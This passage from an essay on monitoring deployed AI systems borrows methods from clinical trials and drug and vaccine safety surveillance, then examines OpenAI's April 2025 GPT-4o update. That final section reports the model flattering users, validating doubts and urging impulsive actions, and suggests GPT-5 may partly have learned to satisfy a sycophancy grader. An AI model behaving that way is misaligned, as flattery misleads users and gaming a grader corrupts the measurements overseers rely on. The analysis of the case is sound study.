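A more awkward problem is that detection slows when trouble starts late. In ordinary weeks the bets mostly lose, and after ten such weeks the product will typically have shrunk to about one two-hundred-thousandth. After a doubling, it would then take about twelve weeks, instead of four, for the product to reach 400. The developer can restart the product at 1, for example after every update. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts for this kind of purpose in its monitor for credit-risk models. But each restart creates another chance of a false alarm, so the developer has to divide the false-alarm budget among the restarts or guarantee a maximum frequency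 of false alarms instead of a lifetime limit.

A confidence sequence gives the same freedom to look at an estimate at any time. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned look. A confidence sequence produces an interval at every look, and the intervals are wide enough that there is a 95% chance they all contain the true values.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that compares an upper bound on the model's error rate before release with a lower bound on its average error rate since release. The alarm sounds if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The total risk of a false alarm is at most the sum of the risks that each bound is wrong. If each of those risks is 2.5%, the total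 is at most 5%.

One standard formula for the upper bound adds √(ln(1/0.025) / 2*n*) to the error rate found in *n* test cases. With 10,000 cases this margin is 1.4 percentage points, so a model that made errors in 5% of them would get an upper bound of 6.4%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm would sound once the lower bound passed 8.4%. The formula is too loose to be useful for rare behaviours, because even with 100,000 replies the margin is 429 cases per 100,000, seven times the assistant's normal rate of harassment. Zhang and colleagues use tighter bounds for their own method.

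Their alarm is also slow to detect an increase in errors long after release, because it tracks the average error rate since release. If the error rate jumped by 10 percentage points after 40 good weeks, the average would take 10 more weeks to rise by 2 points, even with perfect measurement.

### Monitoring when few cases have labels

All these tests depend on knowing which replies were bad, and expert labels are expensive. Grading with a second model is cheap, but the grader's error rate may change. Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods. Suppose the grader marks 9% of 100,000 replies as containing made-up facts. Human reviewers check another 1,000 random replies and find made-up facts in 6%, while the grader marks 8.5% of the same replies. The grader's rate is 2.5 percentage points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 replies is 9 − 2.5 = 6.5%. Because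 the reviewers check a new random sample in each period, the correction adjusts if the grader's error rate changes.

The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the grader is. A poor grader only makes the estimate less precise, and the method can rely on it less as evidence builds up. This is a small example of planned adaptation, since the weight given to the grader may depend only on data from earlier periods. The proof would fail if the developer could choose the weight after seeing the current batch. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on image classification, radio signals and a language model with another model as its judge. They found that it detected problems sooner and more accurately than methods using only labelled or only unlabelled data.

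A plan can also adapt which cases the experts check. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents ATLAS, a procedure that sends experts the labels most likely to affect the final score. It typically reached the desired precision with fewer checks than other methods that also allow stopping at any time. Its statistical guarantee holds even though earlier results influence which cases are checked and when checking stops. With classical formulas for a fixed sample, the guarantee no longer holds if someone stops checking once the answer looks good.

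Monitoring without any labels requires more assumptions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that methods which compare incoming data with earlier data may detect shifts that don't affect a model's overall performance. For example, the assistant's users might start asking about a new film without any rise in harmful replies. D3M, the procedure in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), is designed to ignore such shifts, but its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably from run to run.

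Dolin and colleagues propose two tests run in sequence. The first checks whether the inputs, or their relationship to the correct answers, have changed. If so, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand. If it has, staff look for the patients most affected. This requires fewer labels, but if the first test misses a change that lowers performance, the second never runs. The proposal covers only models that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and excludes chat assistants.

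The choice of test also determines what counts as a change. The monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests whether the model's risk scores still match which borrowers default. A recession that raises defaults across the board should not set it off. A similar test for the assistant might not react to an election that angers everyone, even though users would still receive more harassing replies. A developer that wants to detect both kinds of change has to register two tests.

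### Who sees the results, and who may depart from the rule

In a trial with interim analyses, an independent data monitoring committee usually reviews the results for each treatment group. The committee consists of outside experts, including at least one statistician. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial), the doctors and the patients do not see these results.

Somebody has to look at a trial's interim results, because patients may be suffering harm or missing out on a treatment that clearly works. But if others learn the results, they may behave differently. The FDA draft gives the example of doctors and patients who hear of a small or unfavourable early effect and take it as proof that the treatment fails. Fewer people enrol, and those already in the trial stop taking the drug or drop out. Researchers may also enrol different kinds of patients or assess outcomes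 differently, and no statistical method can correct for this. Pocock gave the same reason for keeping interim results secret in 1978.

A separate group of statisticians therefore prepares the committee's reports, and the committee usually gives the sponsor only a recommendation, such as "continue". But if the protocol contains a formula that sets the new sample size from the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the effect. The draft suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, or keeping the details of the rule in a confidential appendix. The rule is still pre-committed, because it is on record for regulators to check, even though most people involved in the trial can't read it while the trial is running.

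An AI developer can't be kept uninformed in the same way, because it runs the system and has to respond quickly if self-harm content rises. But the product team has the most reason to keep counts down, and staff who see the harassment count climb to 70 may be tempted to reword the grader's instructions before it reaches 74. They would have less opportunity to do this if a separate group ran the grader and told them only when a count crossed a threshold.

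The draft guideline allows departures from some rules. It calls the rules for adaptation "anticipated" and generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the committee departs from those rules. For example, a trial might plan to select the more effective of two doses halfway through. If both worked equally well but the higher one had an unexpected safety problem, the committee should be free to consider that. The plan should list in advance the kinds of reason that could justify a departure. Rules for declaring success early have to be strict, but rules for abandoning a trial that looks hopeless should usually be non-binding, because continuing does not raise the risk of a false success.

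A monitoring plan could adopt a similar asymmetry. It could let staff investigate harassment at a count of 65 if something about it worries them, but not let them ignore a count of 80. Of the two, only permission to ignore a count of 80 would weaken the plan's commitment to act.

E20 is still a draft, as far as ICH's announcements show. ICH endorsed the text for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA published it that September, labelled "Not for implementation". *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list E20 among the guidelines that ICH adopted or reported progress on in June 2026. The November announcement covered in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* was about adopting a different guideline. Drug companies broadly praised E20, but they objected to having to justify an adaptive design more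 thoroughly than a fixed one (Eglovitch, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). They have a point about incentives, since a heavy burden of justification could lead researchers to choose a fixed design and amend it later.

### Medical devices that may change under an approved plan

The FDA already applies planned adaptation to AI in medicine. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new authorization for each significant change to a device, which works badly for software that improves with new data. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA first finalized this guidance in December 2024. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt,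 2025), its scope widened between the draft and the final version, from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them, and an assessment of their impact. In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the model every six months on images from new types of scanner. The company must test each new version on 2,000 images it has never used for training. The new version must find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one without raising the false positive rate by more than one percentage point. If it fails, the old version stays in use. The impact assessment covers the risk that the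 model improves on new scanners but gets worse on old ones.

Suppose the company then discovers that its model can also detect lung tumours. The plan does not cover this use, so the company would need to submit a separate application, however well the model performs. It would also need a new application to relax the one-point limit after a version narrowly fails. A change control plan thus gives the manufacturer a great deal of freedom, but only within limits it described beforehand.

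Such a plan covers changes to the product and need not include much about monitoring it. It is a useful precedent because the manufacturer benefits from committing itself in advance, since it can then release updates without waiting for the FDA. A regulator could offer similar terms to other AI developers that need approval, approving their updates faster if they have already put on record a monitoring plan with specific thresholds and responses.

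Pan and colleagues would require retesting after many kinds of change, not only after a new model. They argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that developers should document every change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. A system that modifies itself would need the same treatment after every modification it keeps. For an assistant that changes several times a month, a written rule is the only practical way to do this, because nobody could negotiate each test separately.

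### What a rule cannot add

Every rule described so far starts from a quantity that somebody has chosen. The developer can use an e-value for self-harm content to decide when to act, and a sampling rule to decide how many more conversations to read. Neither will show that users are becoming emotionally dependent on the assistant if nobody thought to measure dependence, and all 20 running products could stay far below 400 while the problem grew.

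A written rule can add a new behaviour to the list, for example once 50 users report it. But users must first notice and describe the behaviour, and people who depend on the assistant may not see it as something to report. Registering hundreds of extra behaviours as a precaution would not help, because the developer would still have to name each one, and every addition would leave less of the error budget for the others. Vaccine researchers face the same problem, and supplement repeated tests for named conditions with scans across whole families of diagnoses.

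## Signals: how drug safety finds harms nobody listed

Around 1960, many women took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Drug regulators have been looking for harms that nobody listed ever since. According to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, the disaster led European countries to set up spontaneous reporting schemes to catch unexpected reactions. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused a problem describes it to the regulator or the manufacturer, without having to choose from a list of expected harms.

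Regulators need these reports because trials before approval are small, short and limited to selected patients, as *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* explains. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case, and a single case would look like chance. Trials also end too soon to detect delayed harms. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* describes an analysis of cancer reports from people taking drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. For the older, conventional drugs, the median time until the cancer appeared was between 3.6 and 7.1 years, depending on the drug. The reports don't prove that the drugs caused the cancers, but a one-year trial would have ended long before most of them appeared.

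The EU collects its reports in a database called EudraVigilance. The database received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, including updates on earlier cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). A hospital, a patient and a company can each report the same case, and the agency's staff assessed about 203,000 pairs of suspected duplicates that year.

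Even without duplicates, the number of reports is a poor measure of risk. Doctors and patients leave many reactions unreported, and the database doesn't record how many people took each drug. Thirty reports of liver failure would be alarming if 10,000 people had taken the drug, but if ten million had, 30 might be fewer than chance alone would produce.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators get around the missing number of users by comparing a drug's reports with the reports for all other drugs. The counts for one drug and one event, say liver failure, fit in a two-by-two table:

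| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3% of the reports for this drug and 0.3% of the reports for the other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which here is 10. If the drug had no connection with liver failure, the ratio should be close to 1.

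The PRR doesn't require a count of users. Under-reporting doesn't distort it either, as long as people under-report all drugs and events equally. If they report only a tenth of everything, both shares stay the same.

Publicity breaks that condition. If a news story about the drug and liver failure prompts 30 extra reports, the PRR rises from 10 to 19. If the story is about headaches instead and prompts 1,000 headache reports, liver failure drops to 1.5% of the drug's reports and the PRR falls to 5. The drug is equally dangerous in both cases. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* therefore recommends repeating the analysis in another country's database, where people may have different reporting habits.

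*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed the screening criteria many researchers still use: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a table's counts differ from those expected by chance, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level. The liver failure table has a chi-squared value above 200.

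In a test on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK, 481 drug–event pairs met the criteria. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably due to the disease being treated, and 17%, or about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation. The large share of known reactions is good evidence that the method finds real harms, although it doesn't show how many the method missed.

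A ratio based on very few reports is unreliable. Bayesian shrinkage methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that a drug and an event are probably unrelated, and letting the reports pull the estimate away from 1. They use the expected number of reports, which is the drug's total multiplied by the event's total and divided by all the reports in the database. In the example, this is 1,000 × 330 / 101,000, or 3.27. The observed 30 reports are 9.2 times as many. (This is slightly less than the PRR because the comparison now includes the drug's own reports.)

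A simple form of shrinkage adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number before dividing. Its effect depends on how many reports there are:

| Observed reports | Expected reports | Ratio before shrinkage | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.27 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

Empirical Bayes methods use the whole database to estimate how strongly to pull each ratio towards 1. In *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms*, one such method flagged the fewest events, and all of them were known reactions. But even the most sensitive method in that comparison found only 51.2% of the known reactions, so a method that is cautious about small counts can miss many real ones.

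According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of statistic. The guideline advises organizations to measure performance on their own database and to do so again as the database changes.

The guideline also recommends a fixed list as a safety net. Some medical events are so often caused by medicines that a single report is suspicious. Reviewers look at every report of these "designated medical events", whatever the statistics show. The list ensures that staff in the European system look at certain harms, but doesn't limit them to those harms.

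### Fixed deadlines for unnamed harms

A high PRR is only a reason to look more closely. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and an event, and that is likely enough to justify checking. A signal then passes through a series of decisions:

| Step | Who decides | Decision | Timetable |
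|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agency or a national regulator | Whether a pattern deserves a closer look | Screening at least every six months |
| Validation | The same body | Whether there is enough evidence for further analysis | No fixed limit |
| Confirmation | The committee member or country responsible for the drug | Whether the EU's drug safety committee should consider it | 30 days |
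| Prioritization | The safety committee | How urgent it is and which procedure to use | At a committee meeting |
| Assessment | The safety committee | Whether there is a new risk and what to do about it | Usually two months for the company to send data and two for the assessment |
| Action | Regulators and the company | How to carry out the recommendation | Depends on the action |

The committee can recommend measures such as a warning in the product information, a new study, an inspection, or a wider review that may lead to restrictions on the drug. It can also recommend only routine monitoring. In urgent cases, regulators may act before the assessment ends. A company that learns of a safety problem needing urgent attention must notify regulators within three working days.

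None of this requires anyone to predict the harm. The signals the committee considered in 2025 included eyelash growth with a lung cancer drug, nightmares with a dementia drug, and skin reactions around tattoos with six cancer drugs. A list drawn up before release would probably not have included all three. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* notes that detection usually starts with a wide range of events so that regulators can recognise unexpected ones.

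The procedure specifies who must decide, what they must record and, often, the deadline for deciding. Each organization must keep a dated record of its analyses, decisions and reasons. A committee member or country that declines to confirm a signal must send the agency a justification, which is shared with the companies. These requirements matter because much of the process depends on judgement. Staff may dismiss a pair with a high PRR or pursue one with a low PRR, and no formula determines whether they were right.

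In 2025, agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail for drugs with EU-wide authorization. They closed 894, kept 99 under observation and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. Only 33, or 2.7%, reached the safety committee, which received another 27 from national regulators. The agency publishes a list of the signals the committee has discussed, but it doesn't include those that staff closed earlier, so outsiders can follow the 60 that reached the committee much more easily than they can check whether staff closed the right ones.

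By the end of 2025 the committee had finished evaluating 39 of the 60 signals. Twenty-six led to a change in the product information, one led to a wider review, and for the other 12 the committee considered routine monitoring sufficient. The share that led to a change, about two-thirds, is high because these signals had already passed several checks, while many others had been dismissed early. A new warning doesn't prove that the drug causes the event, since regulators may add one when a causal link is only reasonably likely.

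Having more people search the same data added little. From February 2018, the EU required companies with certain drugs to screen the EudraVigilance database and notify regulators of the signals they found. By December 2025, companies had sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has now dropped the requirement for such notifications, but companies should still use the database in their own safety work, according to a European Medicines Agency presentation.

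### A syndrome that combined two items on the list

Before COVID-19 vaccination began, researchers drew up lists of adverse events of special interest, the conditions that safety teams would watch for whether or not anyone suspected the vaccine of causing them. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network that writes case definitions for vaccine research, produced one such list in 2020. It included clotting disorders and thrombocytopenia (a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form) as separate conditions, but not the two occurring together.

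In early 2021 doctors began to see blood clots together with low platelet counts in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's vaccine. Many had clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain blood from the brain. People with few platelets are ordinarily more likely to bleed, and doctors knew the combination only from a few conditions, including a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, as *Aggressive Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombocytopenia and Thrombosis in a Young Woman* explains. Three research groups, one in Germany and Austria, one in Norway and one in the UK, first described the patients. According to *A Three-Case Series of Thrombotic Deaths in Patients over 50 with Comorbidities*, the groups found antibodies in the patients that activate platelets.

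*Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia (VITT)* puts the frequency of the condition at one or two cases per 100,000 people vaccinated. At one in 100,000, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have had an 18% chance of including at least one case.

Clots were on the list, but a monitoring plan that tracked only their total number would not have helped much. If one adult in 1,000 has a clot each year, about 77 people in every million will have one in the four weeks after vaccination by coincidence. The syndrome would add about ten. A count of 77 typically varies by about nine through chance, so the extra cases would be hard to see. On 18 March 2021 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee concluded that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots, but that it might be linked to very rare clots with low platelets.

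The EU had authorized the vaccine on 29 January, and Denmark suspended its use on 11 March. On 7 April, 68 days after authorization, the agency concluded that the product information should list the syndrome as a very rare side effect. Nobody had defined the syndrome when vaccination started.

The United States acted even sooner after authorizing a similar vaccine. The FDA authorized Janssen's vaccine on 27 February 2021, and it and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause on 13 April, after reports of six people with clots in the brain's veins and low platelets, according to Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. Six cases can be enough when officials already know the pattern, and European doctors had described similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine.

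*Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers* notes that the Brighton Collaboration later wrote a formal definition of the syndrome. Researchers could then count it like any other listed event. Finding it had depended on doctors who could scan a patient's brain, count platelets and see that the combination of results was unusual. At a workshop described in *Understanding thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, regulators, scientists and vaccine developers agreed that low- and middle-income countries needed better surveillance after vaccination.

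### What a list does better

Fixed lists work well for harms that researchers can anticipate. In 2005 the FDA licensed a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects the CDC with the medical records of several American healthcare organizations, had chosen in advance to monitor seizures, among other outcomes. In the Datalink's sequential surveillance, researchers compare the number of events after vaccination with the expected number, usually every week, and use a threshold that accounts for the repeated comparisons.

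The surveillance found more seizures than expected among toddlers who had received the combined vaccine. A later analysis estimated that the combined vaccine caused one more fever-related seizure for every 2,300 doses than giving the measles and chickenpox vaccines as separate injections at the same visit. In February 2008 the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines withdrew its preference for the combined version.

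Individual doctors would have struggled to notice this increase. Fever causes seizures in many toddlers, and the older measles vaccine also causes some, so no single case looked strange. Researchers could detect the increase only by comparing rates, which required knowing how many children had received each vaccine. The clotting syndrome, by contrast, was too rare to noticeably raise the total number of clots, but so unusual that a handful of cases stood out.

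The unlisted harm also led to action sooner. The seizure finding took more than two years from licensing, compared with 68 days for the clots. The clots were often fatal, millions of people received the vaccines within weeks, and the rollout drew worldwide attention, so we can't conclude from this comparison that open reporting is generally faster. Still, the clot case shows that the response to an unlisted harm can be fast if people can report it and someone has the authority to act.

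### Searching thousands of diagnoses at once

Tree-based scanning combines the reliable counts of planned surveillance with a much wider search. The CDC and the FDA use it to look for unanticipated reactions to drugs and vaccines, according to *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*. Researchers arrange the standard codes for diagnoses in a tree. One leaf might be clots in the brain's veins, on a branch for diseases of the veins, within a larger branch for the whole circulatory system. The scan tests every leaf and branch, so it can find a large rise in one diagnosis or a small rise spread over several related ones.

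*Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* describes a version of the scan that compares two periods for the same vaccinated people. If a vaccine has no effect, a diagnosis should be equally common in, for example, the first four weeks after the injection and the next four. Comparing people with themselves removes differences that stay constant, such as sex or a chronic illness. The scan can also try many possible risk periods, which is useful when nobody knows how soon a reaction would appear.

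Suppose that 25 people have a certain diagnosis, 20 in the first period and five in the second. If the vaccine has no effect, the chance of a split at least this lopsided toward the first period is about 0.2%. But among 5,000 diagnoses with 25 cases each, about ten would show such a split by chance.

The scan avoids this by judging the most extreme result against what chance would produce across the entire tree. The procedure is as follows:

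1. The software gives every leaf and branch a score for how unusual its pattern is and finds the highest score.
2. It creates 999 artificial datasets with the same cases, but with the timing of each case reassigned at random.
3. It finds the highest score in each artificial dataset.
4. It raises an alarm if the real highest score is among the top 50 of the 1,000.

The scan searches the whole tree of diagnoses, so nobody has to name the harm in advance. If the vaccine has no effect on anything, the chance that the scan raises any alarm is 5%, no matter how many diagnoses the tree contains.

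Scanning many diagnoses lowers the sensitivity for each one. If researchers had named a single diagnosis beforehand, a split of 18 to 7 would be enough for an alarm at the 5% level. With 5,000 independent diagnoses of the same size, it would take 23 to 2. In a real tree, the diagnoses overlap and many have few cases, so the loss of sensitivity is smaller. But a scan will still miss some moderate increases that a short list would catch, which is a good reason to run both.

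*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies that developed or used the technique. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues first applied it to deaths from occupational diseases in 2003, and researchers extended it to drug safety in 2013. Thirty-three of the 44 studies reported statistically significant findings. Like a high PRR, such a finding is a reason for further study, not proof that a drug or vaccine caused harm.

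Rare harms remain difficult to detect. Sixteen of the 44 studies had samples of fewer than 100,000 people, too few to expect even one case of a reaction that affects one in 100,000. The largest sample had about 4.6 million people, which would yield about 46 cases if all of them had received the vaccine. Li and colleagues also describe simulations in which the method raised too many false alarms when samples were small and some diagnoses had no cases in the comparison data.

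Scanning also relies on a list, because the tree is a very long list. Standard diagnosis codes put clots under diseases of the circulatory system and low platelets under diseases of the blood, and the vaccine syndrome had no code of its own in early 2021. A large enough scan might have found an increase in clots in the brain's veins, but it would not have shown that the same patients also had low platelets, the clue that led researchers to the cause.

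### Applying the model to AI

Proposals to apply this system to AI have focused on reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting, in which developers and users would report harms and other incidents after release. It argues that pooling the reports would help developers and regulators learn from them and narrow the gap between what companies and governments know. It also notes that some existing reporting systems accept confidential or anonymized reports to encourage people to come forward.

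Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, see drug surveillance as the closest precedent for tracking AI harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and they consider these counts severe underestimates. They are probably right, but the increase is hard to interpret because the counts, like 30 reports of liver failure, have no denominator. More people were using AI each year and journalists were paying more attention, so recorded incidents could have risen by 55% in 2025 even if each conversation had become safer.

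AI reporting lacks several things that make drug reporting work, and the most important may be the doctor. A patient rarely has to work out alone that a medicine is causing harm, but someone who has become dependent on the chat assistant may have nobody who sees both the conversations and their effects. Therapists, teachers and parents sometimes see both, so a reporting scheme should accept reports from people who have never used the product.

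AI developers also lack a common vocabulary of harms. Drug regulators can count reports of liver failure because staff assign each one a standard medical term. If one AI developer files a complaint under "dependence" and another files a similar one under "excessive use", nobody can count them together. A useful report would also need to identify the model version and any standing instructions, since a developer may change both within a month.

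With shared terms and a shared database, regulators could calculate a PRR for chat assistants. If dependence made up 6% of the reports about one assistant and 2% of the reports about the others, the ratio would be 3. But the method finds only differences between products. If every assistant encouraged dependence equally, the ratio would stay near 1. The addendum to the European guideline warns that an analysis limited to patients who mostly take one class of medicine may hide effects that the whole class shares. Chat assistants are more alike than the drugs in EudraVigilance, so comparisons among them would hide more of these shared effects.

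In other ways AI developers are much better off than drug regulators, who usually can't learn more about a case than what is in the report. When a user reports that an assistant gave dangerous advice about a medicine, the developer can often read the conversation, see which version produced it and search its logs for similar ones. It can also estimate how common such advice is from a random sample of conversations, which is impossible with spontaneous reports alone.

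Logs are complete only for what happens inside the product, and privacy rules may keep staff from reading some of them. They don't show whether the user took the medicine. Someone who ended up in hospital and someone who lost interest both appear as users who stopped writing. Drug reports, by contrast, describe the injury but often include little about how the patient used the drug. A developer that linked user reports to logs would have a fuller account of a harm than either source gives alone.

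The European procedure would be easier to copy than the database. A developer could commit to reading new reports every Monday, deciding within 30 days whether each potential signal needs a full investigation, and recording a reason for every one it closes. Outsiders with access to the records could check whether the developer had kept these commitments, even for harms that nobody had imagined when the plan was written. The developer would need enough staff to do this. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed about 36 potential signals for each one it sent to the safety committee.

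## What "unanticipated" means: failures that AI developers' checks missed

AI developers sometimes publish accounts of failures that their checks missed, but a check can miss a failure in several ways. Suppose the chat assistant starts advising people to stop taking prescribed medicines. If nobody responsible for the assistant had thought of this before release, the failure was unforeseen. If the safety team had discussed it but none of the 20 metrics measured it, the failure was untracked. If a tester saw the assistant do it and managers released the update anyway because other results looked good, the managers overruled a warning.

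Each kind of failure has a different remedy. A developer can deal with an untracked failure by adding a metric to the fixed part of its plan. After an overruled warning, another metric may add little because the company already had the information. It needs a rule about who can stop a release and on what evidence. Unforeseen failures require methods beyond a fixed list of metrics, such as user reports, a small first release or an open-ended search through conversations.

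Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, similarly divided extreme surprises into events that nobody knew about, events that only other people knew about, and events that the assessors considered too improbable to happen. The second category is useful here because a failure that surprises one developer may be familiar to a competitor, and reading the competitor's published tests takes less effort than any search.

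### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April, and all users had it by the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

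The cause lay in training, where OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

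Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, which it calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy.

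The A/B test was weak evidence on this point. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use, and a model that pleases people too much will do well on these measures. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of ratings.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a more specific warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, and report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and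 prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Testers objected in both accounts, but the difference matters because managers can dismiss vague unease more easily than a specific fault.

OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched because the users in the trial had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

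Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But that version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote chief executive Sam Altman admitting that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If OpenAI had scored each past version for sycophancy, it could have seen this before deciding which one to restore.

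OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like ...".

### Why more freedom to adapt would not have been enough

Sycophancy had been foreseen, so this case is a weaker argument for adaptive monitoring than it may appear, even though the fixed tests passed a model that people disliked within two days. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" in the version dated 11 April, two weeks before the launch. It included sample replies marked as violations, such as "I like whichever president you like!" in answer to a user who asked which of two presidents the assistant preferred. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff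 had been discussing the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI had prohibited the behaviour in a document written before the event, so hindsight bias can't explain the prohibition away. The launch process had no metric for the behaviour, so the failure was untracked. A developer can look for such gaps without any special method by noting which metric covers each of its own rules, or why none does.

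Sycophancy could also be measured. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The figures from real traffic are better evidence, but they could have the same blind spots if a similar grader produced them. Even so, a rough metric in April would probably have given OpenAI a number to consider alongside the A/B results, in support of the testers' objection.

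OpenAI had not expected the separate changes to combine as they did, and it admitted that it had not focused on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But a developer can measure an effect without predicting its cause, just as a clinical trial can count deaths from any cause.

A supporter of adaptive monitoring could reply that the vibe checks were open-ended and gave a warning that the fixed tests didn't. That is a good reason to keep them. But managers, who were already free to delay the launch, weighed the warning against the numbers and went ahead. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks. His view seems right, though it relies on OpenAI's own account and adds no new evidence. A rule written in advance would have made it harder for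 managers to overrule the checks.

OpenAI's promise falls short of such a rule because it doesn't specify which signals block a launch, how strong they must be or who decides, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept it. A developer could be more precise by setting a threshold for testers' impressions and estimating the false alarms and missed faults it would produce, as with any other metric. Suppose ten testers try each new version of the assistant without influencing one another, and each has a 10% chance of feeling that a good version is off. If a single objection blocked the release, the developer would hold back 65% of its good versions. If blocking took three objections, it would hold back only 7%. If a real fault gave each tester a 40% chance of objecting, the three-objection rule would still stop 83% of faulty versions.

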